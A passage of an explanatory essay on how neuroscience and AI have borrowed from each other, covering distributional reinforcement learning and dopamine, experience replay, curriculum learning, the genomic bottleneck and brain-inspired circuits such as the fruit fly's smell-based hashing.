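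A later exchange went in the same direction. Ordinary TD learning keeps one number for each state, the average reward to come, so it gives the same value to a slot machine that always pays 5 and one that pays 0 or 10 with equal probability. In *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017) designed a program that learns the probability of each possible total reward. Researchers had studied such distributions before, but only for particular purposes such as avoiding risk. Their program achieved the best results up to then on a standard set of Atari video games.

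It is not obvious why learning the whole distribution should help a program whose only goal is the highest average. One explanation, in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023), is that a network trained on averages learns to tell two situations apart only if their averages differ. A network trained on distributions has to learn more about each situation, which may prove useful later. Most of the evidence for a benefit comes from large neural networks, and *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019) cautions that it may not extend to simpler learners.

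A brain could learn a distribution if many neurons each made their own prediction and differed in how strongly they responded to good and bad surprises. Suppose a cue predicts the slot machine that pays 0 or 10. A neuron whose prediction moves three times as far for good surprises as for bad ones of the same size settles at 7.5, where the upward and downward changes balance: 3 × (10 − 7.5) = 7.5 − 0. A neuron with the opposite bias settles at 2.5, and an unbiased one at 5. For the machine that always pays 5, all three settle at 5. The spread of the predictions represents the uncertainty in the payout.

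Dabney and colleagues looked for this pattern in 2020 in recordings from mice. They measured each dopamine neuron's reversal point, the reward size at which its response changes from a dip to a burst. If each neuron compares the reward with its own prediction, optimistic neurons should have higher reversal points. According to *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning*, reversal points varied from neuron to neuron, neurons that gave more weight to positive errors had higher ones, and researchers could reconstruct the distribution of rewards from the responses. Dabney and colleagues also compared several models of reward learning in the brain, and the distributional one predicted the reversal points best, according to *Reinforcement Learning and its Connections with Neuroscience and Psychology* (2020). *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal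 cortex* reports similar diversity in single neurons of the primate cortex.

The hypothesis behind the brain studies came from AI. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* states that the success of distributional learning in artificial agents inspired those studies. Engineers did not need the dopamine results to adopt the method.

### Replaying old experience

Experience replay has a more complicated history. A program that learns from each event only once wastes most of what the event could teach. In 1992 the computer scientist Long-Ji Lin proposed storing past experiences and training on them repeatedly. Two years later Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton reported that when cells in a rat's hippocampus, a region important for memory, fired together while the animal explored, they tended to fire together again during the sleep that followed. Some earlier recordings had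 suggested the same thing, but the reason Lin gave for replay was an engineering one, to reduce the amount of experience a program needs.

Replay became famous through the deep Q-network (DQN), a DeepMind program that learned to play dozens of Atari games from the screen and the score. In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), Mnih and colleagues call replay "biologically inspired" and also cite Lin. DQN stored its last million frames and trained on random samples from them, using each experience about eight times on average. Consecutive frames of a game are nearly identical, and a network that trains on them in order tends to fit the current scene and lose what it learned from others. Random sampling also solved this problem, which animals may not have in the same form. Unlike DQN's random sampling, replay in the hippocampus often preserves the order of events.

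Mnih and colleagues measured what replay contributes by removing it. They did the same with another component, a copy of the network that they froze for a while and used to compute the *V*(next) term, so that the learner's target didn't move at every step. After 10 million frames of training, the best average scores were:

| Game | Full program | Without replay | Without the frozen copy |
|---|---|---|---|
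| Breakout | 316.8 | 10.2 | 240.7 |
| Enduro | 1,006.3 | 141.9 | 831.4 |
| River Raid | 7,446.6 | 2,867.7 | 4,102.8 |
| Seaquest | 2,894.4 | 1,003.0 | 822.6 |
| Space Invaders | 1,088.9 | 373.2 | 826.3 |

Removing replay cut the score by a factor of about 31 in Breakout and 2.6 to 7 in the other games. Replay was therefore essential to this program, though in Seaquest the frozen copy, a purely technical device, mattered more. The ratios don't measure savings in compute, because they don't show how much longer the program without replay would have had to train to catch up, or whether it ever would.

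### The dispute over dopamine

Since 2022 some neuroscientists have challenged the idea that dopamine signals a TD error at all. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, proposed that an animal learns by looking backwards. When a reward arrives, it updates an estimate of how often the cue comes before rewards. It then converts this into a forecast:

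P(reward follows cue) = P(cue precedes reward) × rate of rewards / rate of cues

If a tone sounds 100 times and ten rewards arrive, each after a tone, the backward probability is 100%, and the forecast is 1 × 10/100 = 10%. In this model, called adjusted net contingency for causal relations (ANCCR), dopamine controls whether and how much the animal learns from a reward.

The two theories differ on how quickly animals should learn. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, trained thirsty mice to expect sugar water after a short tone. One group had about 60 seconds between trials and the other had 600. The first group needed 94 trials on average before they began to lick at the tone, and the second needed 8.8. Both had therefore trained for about an hour and a half, so the first group's extra trials had not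 sped up its learning. The dopamine response to the tone also appeared after about a tenth as many trials in the second group.

ANCCR predicts this because it updates the backward estimate only at rewards, so when rewards are rarer, each must count for more if the estimate is to cover the same stretch of time. In standard TD models the modeller chooses the learning rate, and nothing in the model makes it grow tenfold when the gap does. Burke and colleagues also rewarded only half the tones in one group, which doubled the time between rewards without changing the time between tones. These mice learned after 45 rewards, close to the 44 that the rule predicts and about half of the 91 expected if learning depended on the time between tones. The rule was less accurate with an hour between trials, when mice needed 3.6 trials and it predicted 1.3.

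TD learning fits the data better once a modeller adds a rule that scales its learning rate to the time between rewards. On a standard measure of fit, where lower is better, this model scored 353, compared with 446 for the best ordinary TD model and 347 for ANCCR. Burke and colleagues reasonably object that nothing in TD learning justifies the scaling, but much of the evidence against TD here concerns the speed of learning rather than the error signal.

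Their other result does bear on the signal, and it is hard for simple TD models to explain. In the worked example, a missing reward on the fourth trial would produce an error of −0.875, larger in size than the 0.5 at the light, so the dip for a missing reward should appear as early as the response to the cue. But in the mice that received half their rewards, the cue response emerged after about 25 unrewarded trials and the dip only after about 107. Earlier recordings were also hard for these models to explain. *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling* reports that in mice the response to an expected reward shrank within one session, while the response to the cue took weeks to grow.

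Replay might also explain the effect of long gaps. Mice might mentally repeat a trial while they wait, and so learn from it many times. Burke and colleagues tested this by playing unrewarded tones during the long gaps. The tones should have competed with the rewarded trials for replay, but the mice still learned in about nine trials. If the brain replays rewarded events more often, as some evidence suggests, replay could even be how animals look backwards.

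Presenting a cue without its reward stops an animal from responding, but the animal relearns quickly, so the memory must survive. Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026), in the preprint *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, tested whether rewards without the cue erase the memory, as they should if it records what comes before rewards. Mice that received rewards after a different cue relearned the original cue as slowly as they had first learned it, and 40% never relearned it. Suppressing dopamine neurons during those rewards protected the memory.

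These three studies share authors from one group at the University of California, San Francisco. A group at Harvard has evidence for TD learning. In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, also a preprint, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) used light to activate neurons in the nucleus accumbens whose activity resembles a learned value. The stimulation followed seven patterns, such as steady pulses and rising or falling ramps. Dopamine rose when the stimulation started, fell when it stopped, and stayed slightly below its normal level in between. This is what γ*V*(next) − *V*(now) gives when γ is less than 1, and an equation with one TD step fitted better than simpler models and as well as more complex ones. The fit implies a γ of about 0.53 per second, so in this circuit a reward one second away counts for about half as much as an immediate one. The circuit responded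 this way in mice that had not been trained on the patterns.

Artificial stimulation shows what a circuit can compute, and Campbell and colleagues acknowledge that natural behaviour involves other circuits. But when they silenced the same region in mice working for water, dopamine responses to expected rewards grew while responses to unexpected ones did not, as if the expected rewards were no longer expected. The two groups' results are compatible in principle, because a circuit could compute a temporal difference while something else, perhaps the time since the last reward, sets how much the animal learns from it.

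Another candidate comes from *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events* (Balsam, Simpson and colleagues, 2024), which argues that learning depends on how much a cue reveals about the timing of the reward. Burke and colleagues reply that such theories predict no change when half the rewards disappear. Dudhabhate and Costa think the strongest objections to the TD account come from experiments in which dopamine supports learning with no reward at all. They expect researchers either to revise the account substantially or to abandon it.

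### What agreement between brains and machines is worth

Engineers borrowed the principle that learning follows surprise, and most of the equation for it, from the study of animals. They worked out for themselves how to learn from delayed rewards, how to learn a distribution, and why to store old experiences. None of these ideas came from dopamine recordings.

Gershman thinks it is still useful when engineers propose an algorithm and neuroscientists then find it in the brain. He sees this as a good clue that the algorithm is on the right track, at least for building something like human intelligence. He considers such a match neither necessary nor sufficient, but a helpful extra test when existing benchmarks don't separate the candidate algorithms.

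How good a clue this agreement is depends on how it came about. Neuroscientists looked for TD learning and distributional learning in the brain because the algorithms already worked in machines, so they were more likely to find these than an equally good method that no engineer had thought of. The same data can also fit more than one theory. The classic dopamine responses seemed for years to be a signature of TD learning, but ANCCR accounts for them too. The case for distributional coding seems stronger here, because the theory predicted a relation between reversal points and biases that nobody had another reason to expect.

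Agreement between the brain and an algorithm matters least when the algorithm already works. If dopamine turns out not to signal a TD error, backgammon programs will play as well as before. A mismatch may be more valuable to engineers, because it can reveal a method they don't yet have. Mice learn as much from nine widely spaced rewards as from 94 frequent ones, and they may be using such a method. However, Burke and colleagues compared their models only with the behaviour of mice and didn't test them on any task for machines.

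## Does teaching from easy to hard, as with children and animals, save training?

The mice with widely spaced rewards showed that the arrangement of an animal's experience matters as well as the amount. Schools teach addition before algebra, and a dog trainer asks for a two-second "stay" before a two-minute one. Engineers call the same approach curriculum learning when they use it to train a neural network. It changes only which examples the network sees at each stage of training, not the network's design or its learning rule.

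A curriculum needs a measure of difficulty and a schedule. With 50,000 labelled photographs, for example, the network might train on the easiest 10,000 for ten passes, then on the easiest 20,000, and so on until it has them all. Ordinary training draws at random from all 50,000 from the start. Supporters claim that starting with easy examples helps a network reach a good solution sooner, or find a better one.

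### Starting small

Animal trainers teach from easy to hard by shaping, a method associated with the psychologist B. F. Skinner. A trainer who wants a pigeon to turn in a circle first rewards any slight turn, and then only larger ones. Shaping is a human technique, but natural selection gave children brains that mature while they learn, and the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman thought this might have a similar effect.

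*Learning and development in neural networks* (Elman, 1993) describes training a small recurrent network to predict the next word in sentences from an artificial language, such as "boys who chase dogs see girls". To predict "see" and not "sees", the network has to retain "boys" across the clause in between. It failed to learn the language when Elman trained it on the full mixture of sentences from the start. It succeeded when he split training into five phases of 10,000 sentences each. The first phase had only simple sentences, and the share of complex ones rose by 25 percentage points per phase until it reached 100%.

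Children hear complex sentences from the beginning, so Elman also tried a version he considered more realistic. He used the full mixture of sentences throughout, but at first he erased the network's memory after every three or four words. Over five phases he lengthened this span and finally stopped erasing. This network also learned, although its first phase took 12 passes through the sentences instead of five. Elman suggested that a long childhood, which seems purely a disadvantage for a species, might help children learn language by limiting what they can take in.

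Rohde and Plaut could not reproduce the benefit. In *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language* (1997), they used a similar network and a slightly more English-like language, with rules such as only dogs being able to bark. They trained 240 networks for 26 passes each, half on a mixture with 75% complex sentences from the start and half on simple sentences first. Starting with simple sentences did not improve the average result in any of the six versions of the language. They found a significant benefit only in an extreme variant, where every sentence was complex and nothing in a relative clause depended on the rest of the sentence.

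Rohde and Plaut then repeated the comparison with training settings close to Elman's. Networks that started with the full mixture had an error of 0.088, and those that started with simple sentences had 0.107, the opposite of Elman's result. With Rohde and Plaut's own settings, the error on the same kind of language was 0.0042. Better settings therefore reduced the error about 20 times, while the order of the sentences changed it by about a fifth. Elman's network may have failed on the full language because of poor settings, though he had tried several.

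Rohde and Plaut think that recurrent networks learn short-range patterns first on their own. A network that sees only simple sentences can develop a poor way of representing them, which it must rebuild when complex ones arrive. Their longer article, *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence* (1999), reports that limiting the network's memory also hindered learning as the languages became more like English. Researchers are still studying the idea of a growing memory. In *Developmentally-plausible Working Memory Shapes a Critical Period for Language Acquisition*, Mita, Yoshida and Oseki (2025) restrict a modern language model's working memory early in training and then relax the limit exponentially.

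### Squares before rectangles

Bengio, Louradour and colleagues introduced the term "curriculum learning" in *Curriculum Learning* (2009), where they set out to show that the order of training examples can help in machine learning generally. They defined a curriculum as a sequence of training mixtures that become more varied, in which no example loses weight and the last mixture is the full training set. They compared this to a method mathematicians use on problems with many misleading dips, which is to solve a smoothed version of the problem first and then restore the detail little by little.

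Bengio and colleagues' clearest experiment used small images of rectangles, ellipses and triangles. The easy set contained only squares, circles and equilateral triangles. Networks that trained on the easy set for the first 128 of up to 256 passes did best on new images from the full range of shapes. Because these networks had seen more images in total, the researchers also trained networks on both sets mixed together, but those networks did significantly worse.

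They also trained a network to rank possible next words in Wikipedia text. The curriculum began with passages that contained only the 5,000 most common words and added 5,000 words on each pass, up to 20,000. The ordinary network trained on all 20,000 from the start. After more than a billion training steps, the average logarithm of the correct word's rank was 2.78 with the curriculum and 2.83 without. If these are natural logarithms, the correct word typically ranked about 16th instead of 17th. The difference was statistically significant but very small.

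### Is it the order that helps?

A curriculum starts with a training set that is both small and easy. To separate the effects of size and difficulty, Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, trained more than 25,000 networks to classify images. They scored each picture's difficulty by how reliably networks trained on other pictures classified it correctly. They tried 180 schedules for enlarging the training set, each with the pictures ordered easiest first, hardest first and randomly.

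The best of 180 schedules will probably beat an average ordinary run by luck. Wu and colleagues therefore also trained 540 ordinary networks, grouped them in threes and compared the schedules with the best of the 180 group averages. After 100 passes through the CIFAR pictures, no schedule in any order was significantly better. On CIFAR-10, a random order gave the best average.

Networks seem to learn in an order of their own even without a curriculum. Wu and colleagues compared 142 combinations of architecture and training method, all without a curriculum, and found that similar networks learned the same pictures early and the same ones late. A curriculum that follows this order adds little to what training already does.

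Easiest-first training helped when Wu and colleagues cut the training to about five passes, and it helped more when they cut it to one. Hardest-first training did not help in either case. With only one pass's worth of training, even a random order beat ordinary training, which suggests that when training is very short, showing a network a few pictures repeatedly works better than showing it all of them once.

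These gains don't necessarily save compute, because working out which pictures are easy also takes compute. For one version of the difficulty score, Wu and colleagues trained four networks for 30 passes each on three quarters of the pictures. That equals 90 passes through the full set, though with a smaller network, while the runs that benefited lasted only one to five passes. Scoring would save compute overall only if researchers reused the scores many times or had a measure that took less compute, such as sentence length.

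Training on the easiest examples first helped more, and more reliably, when some labels were wrong. When Wu and colleagues scrambled the labels of 20% to 80% of the pictures, easiest-first training won by a wide margin at every level. A picture of a cat labelled "lorry" gets a high difficulty score from a network that has learned from other pictures, so it comes last. At 20% and 60% scrambled labels, the best schedules never used the mislabelled pictures. The difficulty score was filtering out bad data, and that filter would work without any gradual schedule. Bengio and colleagues had seen a small version of this effect, in which a simple classifier had an error rate of 16.3% after training only on clean examples and 17.1% after training on all of them.

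Wu and colleagues found the same pattern on larger sets of food photographs, but they warn against generalizing to very different tasks.

### A child's ration of text

Children hear fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, while modern language models typically train on 1,000 to 10,000 times as many. The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, asks researchers to train the best model they can on roughly as many words as a child hears. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) describes the first round, in which entrants had 10 million or 100 million words. More than half of the text was speech, such as film subtitles and conversations, and about 40% was intended for children or suitable for them.

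In many of the 31 papers, researchers tried a curriculum. Warstadt and colleagues call these attempts "largely unsuccessful", with modest improvements in some cases. One team systematically tested a range of curricula and found few gains over ordinary training. In this contest, improving the model's design helped much more than improving the order of its training data. The most successful entries used a reworked Transformer called LTG-BERT, and they did better on the challenge's tests than Llama 2, a model trained on trillions of words.

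The winner of the track that allowed extra non-text data trained on one source at a time, such as all the subtitles together, and shuffled the sources on every pass. It did not order its data by difficulty.

The failure of the curricula is consistent with the results on images, where Wu and colleagues found no benefit when networks had plenty of passes through the data. BabyLM limited the amount of text but let entrants go through it as often as they liked. *The 2nd BabyLM Challenge* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2024) relaxed the rules by letting entrants assemble their own text within the same word limits. An entry that did well under these rules might have succeeded because of its choice of text, whatever the order.

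### When hard examples give no direction

Order matters far more on a problem that mathematicians call parity. Suppose six of the 100 switches on a wall control a lamp, which is lit when an even number of those six are down. A learner sees many settings of the switches, along with whether the lamp was lit, and has to predict whether it will be lit. The six switches could be any of about 1.2 billion combinations.

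If every switch is equally likely to be up or down, the position of any single switch says nothing about the lamp, even if it is one of the six. Nor do any two, or any five. Only all six together determine the answer. Now suppose each switch is down only one time in ten. The lamp is then usually lit, and putting one of the six down usually turns it off:

| How often switches are down | Lamp lit when one of the six is up | Lamp lit when one of the six is down | Lamp lit when an unconnected switch is up or down |
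|---|---|---|---|
| Half the time | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| One time in ten | 66% | 34% | 63% |

With half the switches down, the six that matter look like the other 94, so gradient descent has no useful direction to move the weights. With few switches down, each of the six stands out on its own, so the network can make progress by finding some of them before it finds them all.

Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023), in *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, prove that training on easy examples first can make a large difference even when both training methods have the same data. Their training set is nearly all hard examples, with a small fraction of easy ones mixed in. Ordinary training averages over a random batch at each step, and noise from the hard examples hides the small contribution of the easy ones. The curriculum trains on the easy examples first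 and then on everything. Anyone can pick out the easy examples by counting the switches that are down, without knowing which switches matter.

When there are *d* switches and fewer than one example in *d*⁴ is easy, the curriculum needs a number of steps roughly proportional to *d*, while ordinary training of a network of similar size needs at least about *d*². Ignoring constants and smaller factors, the wall of 100 switches takes 100 steps with the curriculum and at least 10,000 without it, and the gap widens as *d* grows.

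The theorem compares training steps, not examples. Only one example in *d*⁴ is easy, or one in 100 million here, so the training set must be enormous to include enough easy ones. The proof applies to a version of gradient descent with added noise. Nobody yet knows how to prove the lower limit for the ordinary version, though Abbe and colleagues don't expect it to do better. Knowing that the problem is a parity helps more than knowing which examples are easy, because a standard algebraic method solves parity from about as many examples as there are switches.

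Photographs are rarely like this. A patch of fur is some evidence of a cat whatever else is in the picture, so even a hard photograph usually gives gradient descent some direction.

### When no reward ever comes

Reinforcement learning often does resemble the wall of switches. Suppose a program must make ten correct moves in a row, with four possible moves each time, to earn its only reward. Moving at random, it succeeds about once in a million attempts (4^10). Until its first success, temporal-difference learning can't help, because all the predictions and rewards are zero, so the errors are zero too.

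A curriculum can start the program one move from the goal, where a random move succeeds one time in four. Once the program has learned that move, it starts two moves away and has only one new move to find. Finding all ten moves this way takes about 40 attempts on average, plus the practice needed to learn each one. This cuts the search by a factor of about 26,000.

This works only if the long task ends with the same moves as the short one and somebody can put the program close to the goal. Putting it there is easy in a simulated maze but hard for a robot that has to cook dinner. Shaping instead rewards rough attempts, so the trainer must know what a rough attempt looks like. Some researchers have tried to automate these choices with a second program that acts as a teacher, and Wu and colleagues report that such methods have proved useful in reinforcement learning.

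Developers of language models now face the same difficulty. After a model has learned from ordinary text, they often train it further with reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. The model attempts each problem several times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 tries on average has a 0.16% chance of solving it at least once in 16 tries. If it solves the problem one time in four, the chance is 99%. The model also learns nothing from a problem it always solves, because there are no failures to compare with the successes.

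The most useful problems are therefore those the model sometimes solves. Bengio and colleagues suggested in 2009 that a learner should concentrate on examples near the limit of its abilities. In this kind of training, measuring difficulty also takes little extra computation, since the model's success rate comes from attempts it has to make anyway.

How much a developer saves by sorting the problems depends on how many are within the model's reach. If one in ten is, the model will still learn something from a random mixture, but it will waste about nine tenths of its attempts. Sorting could then cut the number of attempts by at most a factor of ten, and by less as the model improves and more problems come within reach. If none is within reach, the model learns nothing from the mixture however long it trains, and easier problems can allow it to start learning.

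A curriculum can therefore cut training by many orders of magnitude when the learner gets nothing from the hard examples alone and easier ones that share part of the solution are available. It saves much less when the hard examples are merely noisy or time is short, and usually nothing when a network can learn a little from every example and has time to go through them repeatedly. For language models, the first stage of training, on ordinary text, may already do much of what a curriculum would do. A model that has read millions of worked solutions can solve some problems before reinforcement learning begins, so unlike the program that moves at random, it can earn rewards from the start.

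## Does copying more of the brain help?

Engineers who borrow from biology have usually taken only one principle. Convolutional networks use local windows like those of the visual cortex but don't copy the variety of its cells, and temporal-difference learning draws on the psychology of surprise but not on dopamine recordings. Some researchers think engineers stopped borrowing too early, and that studying brains more closely would shorten the remaining search. Others think engineers will get further by working on the problems directly.

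### Who taught whom?

The best-known argument for borrowing from the brain is in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017), by Hassabis, Kumaran and two colleagues, all of whom worked at the AI company DeepMind. They assume that there are a vast number of possible designs and that very few would reach human-level intelligence. Because the human brain is the only proof that such a design exists, they think it makes sense to study how it works. They want to borrow its algorithms, not its chemistry, and they treat biological plausibility as a guide rather than a requirement.

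Two of their examples are training techniques. Dropout switches off a random subset of a network's units for each training example, an idea motivated by the randomness with which real neurons fire. Elastic weight consolidation addresses the tendency of a network learning a second task to overwrite what it learned for the first. Studies had shown that some synapses strengthened by learning stay enlarged and become harder to change, and that animals forget the task if researchers reverse the enlargement. The algorithm likewise estimates how much each weight matters to the first task and holds the important ones near their old values, as if with a spring.

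In *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2023), Zador, Escola and colleagues call neuroscience "an essential driver" of progress in AI and want governments to pay for more of it. They would train researchers in both fields and build a shared computing facility, as physicists share a particle accelerator. Their goal is an "embodied Turing test", which an artificial beaver would pass by building dams as a real beaver does. Evolution spent hundreds of millions of years on perception and movement and very little time on abstract thought, so they expect that a machine with an animal's abilities would be most of the way to having a human's. AI has so far developed in a different order, with language models holding conversations before any robot could build a nest. Zador and colleagues reply that those models still had trouble with physical common sense.

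Gershman looks at the same history and concludes that ideas flowed mostly from AI to neuroscience. Convolution and temporal-difference learning are his main evidence.

The disagreement is partly about definitions. Hassabis and colleagues count psychology and every other study of the brain or behaviour as neuroscience. By that definition reinforcement learning clearly has roots in neuroscience, since Sutton and Barto set out to explain how animals learn. Gershman asks whether biological and behavioural data led directly to the algorithm, which is a much harder test to pass. The two sides agree more about using the brain to check algorithms. Hassabis and colleagues would put extra engineering effort into an algorithm that performs poorly in machines but turns out to be central to the brain. Gershman similarly treats such matches as a clue, but he warns against reducing the brain to a single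 score for engineers to maximise.

### Is "loose inspiration" a claim anyone can test?

Gershman agrees that inspiration from biology will always be loose, because nobody could copy every detail and trying would probably be a mistake. But he worries that this makes the term "brain-inspired" almost meaningless. If a network counts as brain-inspired because it has many simple units with adjustable connections, then so does nearly every modern AI system.

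Anyone making even a stricter version of the claim has to say which details matter. Hubel and Wiesel also reported that simple cells differ in how fast they fire at rest, how they respond to movement, and which eye drives them. Fukushima's network included none of this, and the recordings alone could not have shown him whether he was right to leave it out. Gershman argues that a researcher needs a theory of the computation before the data can help. Information theory and Fourier analysis, for example, came into neuroscience from other fields.

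Choosing which details to copy is no easier now. *Artificial intelligence meets brain theory (again)* describes a workshop that the BRAIN Initiative of the US National Institutes of Health held in November 2024. The programme included talks on computing with astrocytes (a type of brain cell other than neurons), the branches through which neurons receive signals, insects, and realistic models of brain circuits. Zador and colleagues also consider this choice the greatest challenge, which is one reason they want researchers trained in both neuroscience and AI.

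At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Exploring the Bidirectional Relationship Between Artificial Intelligence and Neuroscience* (2024), Ankit Patel, a neuroscientist and engineer, said that building powerful AI no longer requires insight from neuroscience experiments, only more data and processing power. He wants funders to set a higher bar for experiments proposed as a way to advance AI. But he also said that people learn from fewer examples than current models do, and that understanding the inductive biases humans evolved would help AI.

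Sceptics probably concede most on energy. According to Zador and colleagues, training the language model GPT-3 took more than 1,000 megawatt-hours, while a brain runs on about 20 watts. A brain would take about 5,700 years to use as much energy. Gershman thinks biology is a useful guide here, and he once suggested that a new Harvard institute for brain-inspired AI limit its computing to the power of a light bulb, though the institute did not take up the idea. However, much of the brain's advantage may come from its hardware, since neurons send brief, infrequent pulses that use little energy. A chip that worked this way could use less electricity without reducing the number of operations or training examples.

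It is easier to test whether a part copied from the brain improves a machine than to establish what inspired someone decades ago, because researchers can remove the part and measure what changes.

### How much is there to copy?

Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains*, argues that animals do well mainly because they are born with much of what they need. A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different shapes, and pups raised by foster mothers of the other species still dig like their biological parents. Zador therefore thinks many engineers are trying to copy the wrong thing when they look for the learning algorithm that lets a child learn from so little.

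All of this has to pass from parent to offspring through a genome that, as Cotra's figures showed, is too small to list the brain's connections. Zador estimates how long the full list would be. To name one of 10^11 neurons as the target of a connection takes log2(10^11), or about 37 bits. With 10^14 connections, the list comes to

37 × 10^14 = 3.7 × 10^15 bits

The genome has about 3 × 10^9 letters of two bits each, or 6 × 10^9 bits, which is roughly 600,000 times too small. Even that assumes that every letter serves the brain, which *Lost in translation* calls implausible.

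The genome of the worm *C. elegans* holds about 200 million bits, far more than the roughly 90,000 needed for a complete table of which of its 302 neurons connect to which. In larger brains, the genome can pass on only compressed rules for wiring, a limit Zador calls the genomic bottleneck. One such rule, "connect to your four nearest neighbours", can wire a grid of any size. *Constructive connectomics* proposes a more realistic rule, in which the family tree of dividing cells leaves gradients of gene activity across the brain, and growing nerve fibres follow these gradients. It estimates that a plain list of a mouse's connections would take up about 10 terabytes, but notes that this overstates the information needed, because such a list could also describe wirings that no brain could grow.

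Zador suspects that the genome's limited capacity is an advantage. A genome too small to store the answer to every problem has to store general rules, which are more likely to work on new problems. The visual and auditory cortex are wired quite similarly, which suggests that both use the same basic circuit. Convolution is one of these general rules, and he thinks there may be many more to find.

The bottleneck therefore limits what there is to copy from the genome to less than a gigabyte. Even a tiny part of that could help enormously, since a few dozen well-chosen bits could shorten a blind search by many orders of magnitude. Those bits are hard to find because nobody can yet read the wiring rules from the genome, so researchers must infer them from grown brains. Zador hoped that detailed maps would help, such as a project to chart every synapse in a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. The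 essay in The Transmitter questions this, noting that engineers know every connection in ChatGPT and still don't understand how it works.

### Squeezing a network through a genome

In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues tested the idea on artificial networks. They used a small network, representing the genome, to generate the weights of a larger one, representing the brain. Each neuron in the large network has a label of ones and zeros, like a set of molecular tags on a cell. The small network receives the labels of two neurons and calculates the strength of the connection between them. Repeating this for every pair produces the large network.

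To find a good genome, Shuvaev and colleagues trained the large network briefly on its task, then trained the small one to reproduce the resulting weights as well as it could. They replaced the large network's weights with this imperfect copy and repeated the cycle. The score that matters is how well the large network performs straight after the small one has generated it, before any further training:

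| Task | Compression | Score before training | Score after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 322 times | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1,038 times | 79% | 98% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 92 times | 76% | 89% |

An untrained network scores about 10% on either task. For the digits, 1,973 numbers were enough to generate a network with 636,010 numbers. On the video game BeamRider, performance remained excellent up to about 3,500-fold compression.

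The method should also suit very large networks, because the labels grow slowly with the number of neurons. Shuvaev and colleagues put the human cortex at roughly ten billion neurons, which would need labels of only 34 bits each. They estimate that a list of the cortex's connections would take about 260 terabytes, even though most pairs of neurons are not connected.

The compressed networks started well but did not learn faster. On CIFAR-10, they improved at the same rate as an ordinary network that had already reached the same score. This counts against the idea that innate structure makes learning quick, since here it only gave the networks a head start.

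The results on new tasks were mixed. A genome from the digits slightly slowed learning on pictures of clothes, but the CIFAR-10 genome did much better on photographs of house numbers. Starting from the ordinary trained weights cut the training needed from about 20 passes through the data to one, and the genome worked equally well with 92 times fewer numbers. When the researchers transferred only the first layer, the compressed version reached 50% accuracy in 3.2 passes and the uncompressed one in 4.8. Transferring only the last two layers slowed learning, so the useful general rules seem to be in the early layers.

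The clearest sign that compression favours general solutions came from a simulated cheetah. Ordinary training often taught it to tumble or slide on its back, which earned as much reward as running. With compressed networks, it ran normally. When the researchers raised gravity by half, these networks adapted much sooner than uncompressed ones, which had to unlearn the tumbling or sliding.

The experiment did not reduce the total search. For the digits, Shuvaev and colleagues ran 500 cycles, each on a sixth of the training images, or about 83 passes in all, while ordinary training reaches 98% in about 20. They also used gradients for the outer loop and fed learned weights back into the genome, neither of which natural selection can do. The experiment does show that a short description of a good network exists, at least for small tasks. Once an engineer has found such a description, it would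 save nearly all the training.

### Transplanting a known circuit

Engineers can also copy a circuit that neuroscientists have described. In 2020 Joel Dapello, Tiago Marques and colleagues built VOneNets, which are standard image networks with a simulated primary visual cortex, the first stage of visual processing in the cortex, at the front. The front end had filters for stripes of various widths and angles, based on recordings from monkeys. It also had simulated simple and complex cells and random noise like that of real neurons. Training changed only the layers behind it.

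On the ImageNet photographs, the transplant helped most against adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image that an attacker calculates to mislead the network. A standard ResNet-50 got about 16% of the attacked images right, and the version with the simulated cortex got about 51%. On images with ordinary damage such as blur or fog, accuracy rose by only about one percentage point, and on clean images it fell by about four. The noise gave most of the protection against attacks, and an engineer could add noise to a network without knowing anything about the cortex. The transplant made the network more robust, but these figures give no sign that it saved training examples or compute.

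The front end also copied a simplified theory of the visual cortex. Gershman notes that models based on Hubel and Wiesel's description explain a surprisingly small part of what cells there do, so a poor result with such a front end would not prove that copying the real circuit is useless.

The fruit fly's smell circuit is a better example. In 2017, Sanjoy Dasgupta, Charles Stevens and Saket Navlakha showed that it amounts to a method for quickly finding similar items in a large collection, a standard problem in computing. The usual solution, locality-sensitive hashing, gives each item a short tag of ones and zeros so that similar items tend to get similar tags. A program then compares the tags instead of the items.

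The fly expands a smell signal before shrinking it, which engineers had not normally done. About 50 neurons carry the smell to some 2,000 Kenyon cells, a 40-fold expansion. Each Kenyon cell adds up the activity of about six randomly chosen inputs. The circuit then silences all but the most active 5%, which form the tag. In Dasgupta and colleagues' tests with short tags, this method found similar items two to three times as accurately as the usual one. *A Drosophila-inspired intelligent olfactory biomimetic sensing system for gas recognition* applies the same method to an electronic nose, expanding 16 numbers to 640 and keeping the top 32. Since each of the 640 units samples only about a tenth of the inputs, the expansion takes roughly 1,000 additions instead of 10,240 multiplications. *Using DenseFly algorithm for cell searching on massive scRNA-seq datasets* uses the fly's method and a later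 variant to search for similar cells.

This is a very direct case of borrowing from the brain, and it fits Gershman's argument rather well. Computer scientists had already defined the problem and knew what a good solution should do, so they could recognise one in the fly. They also had a small circuit with known wiring.

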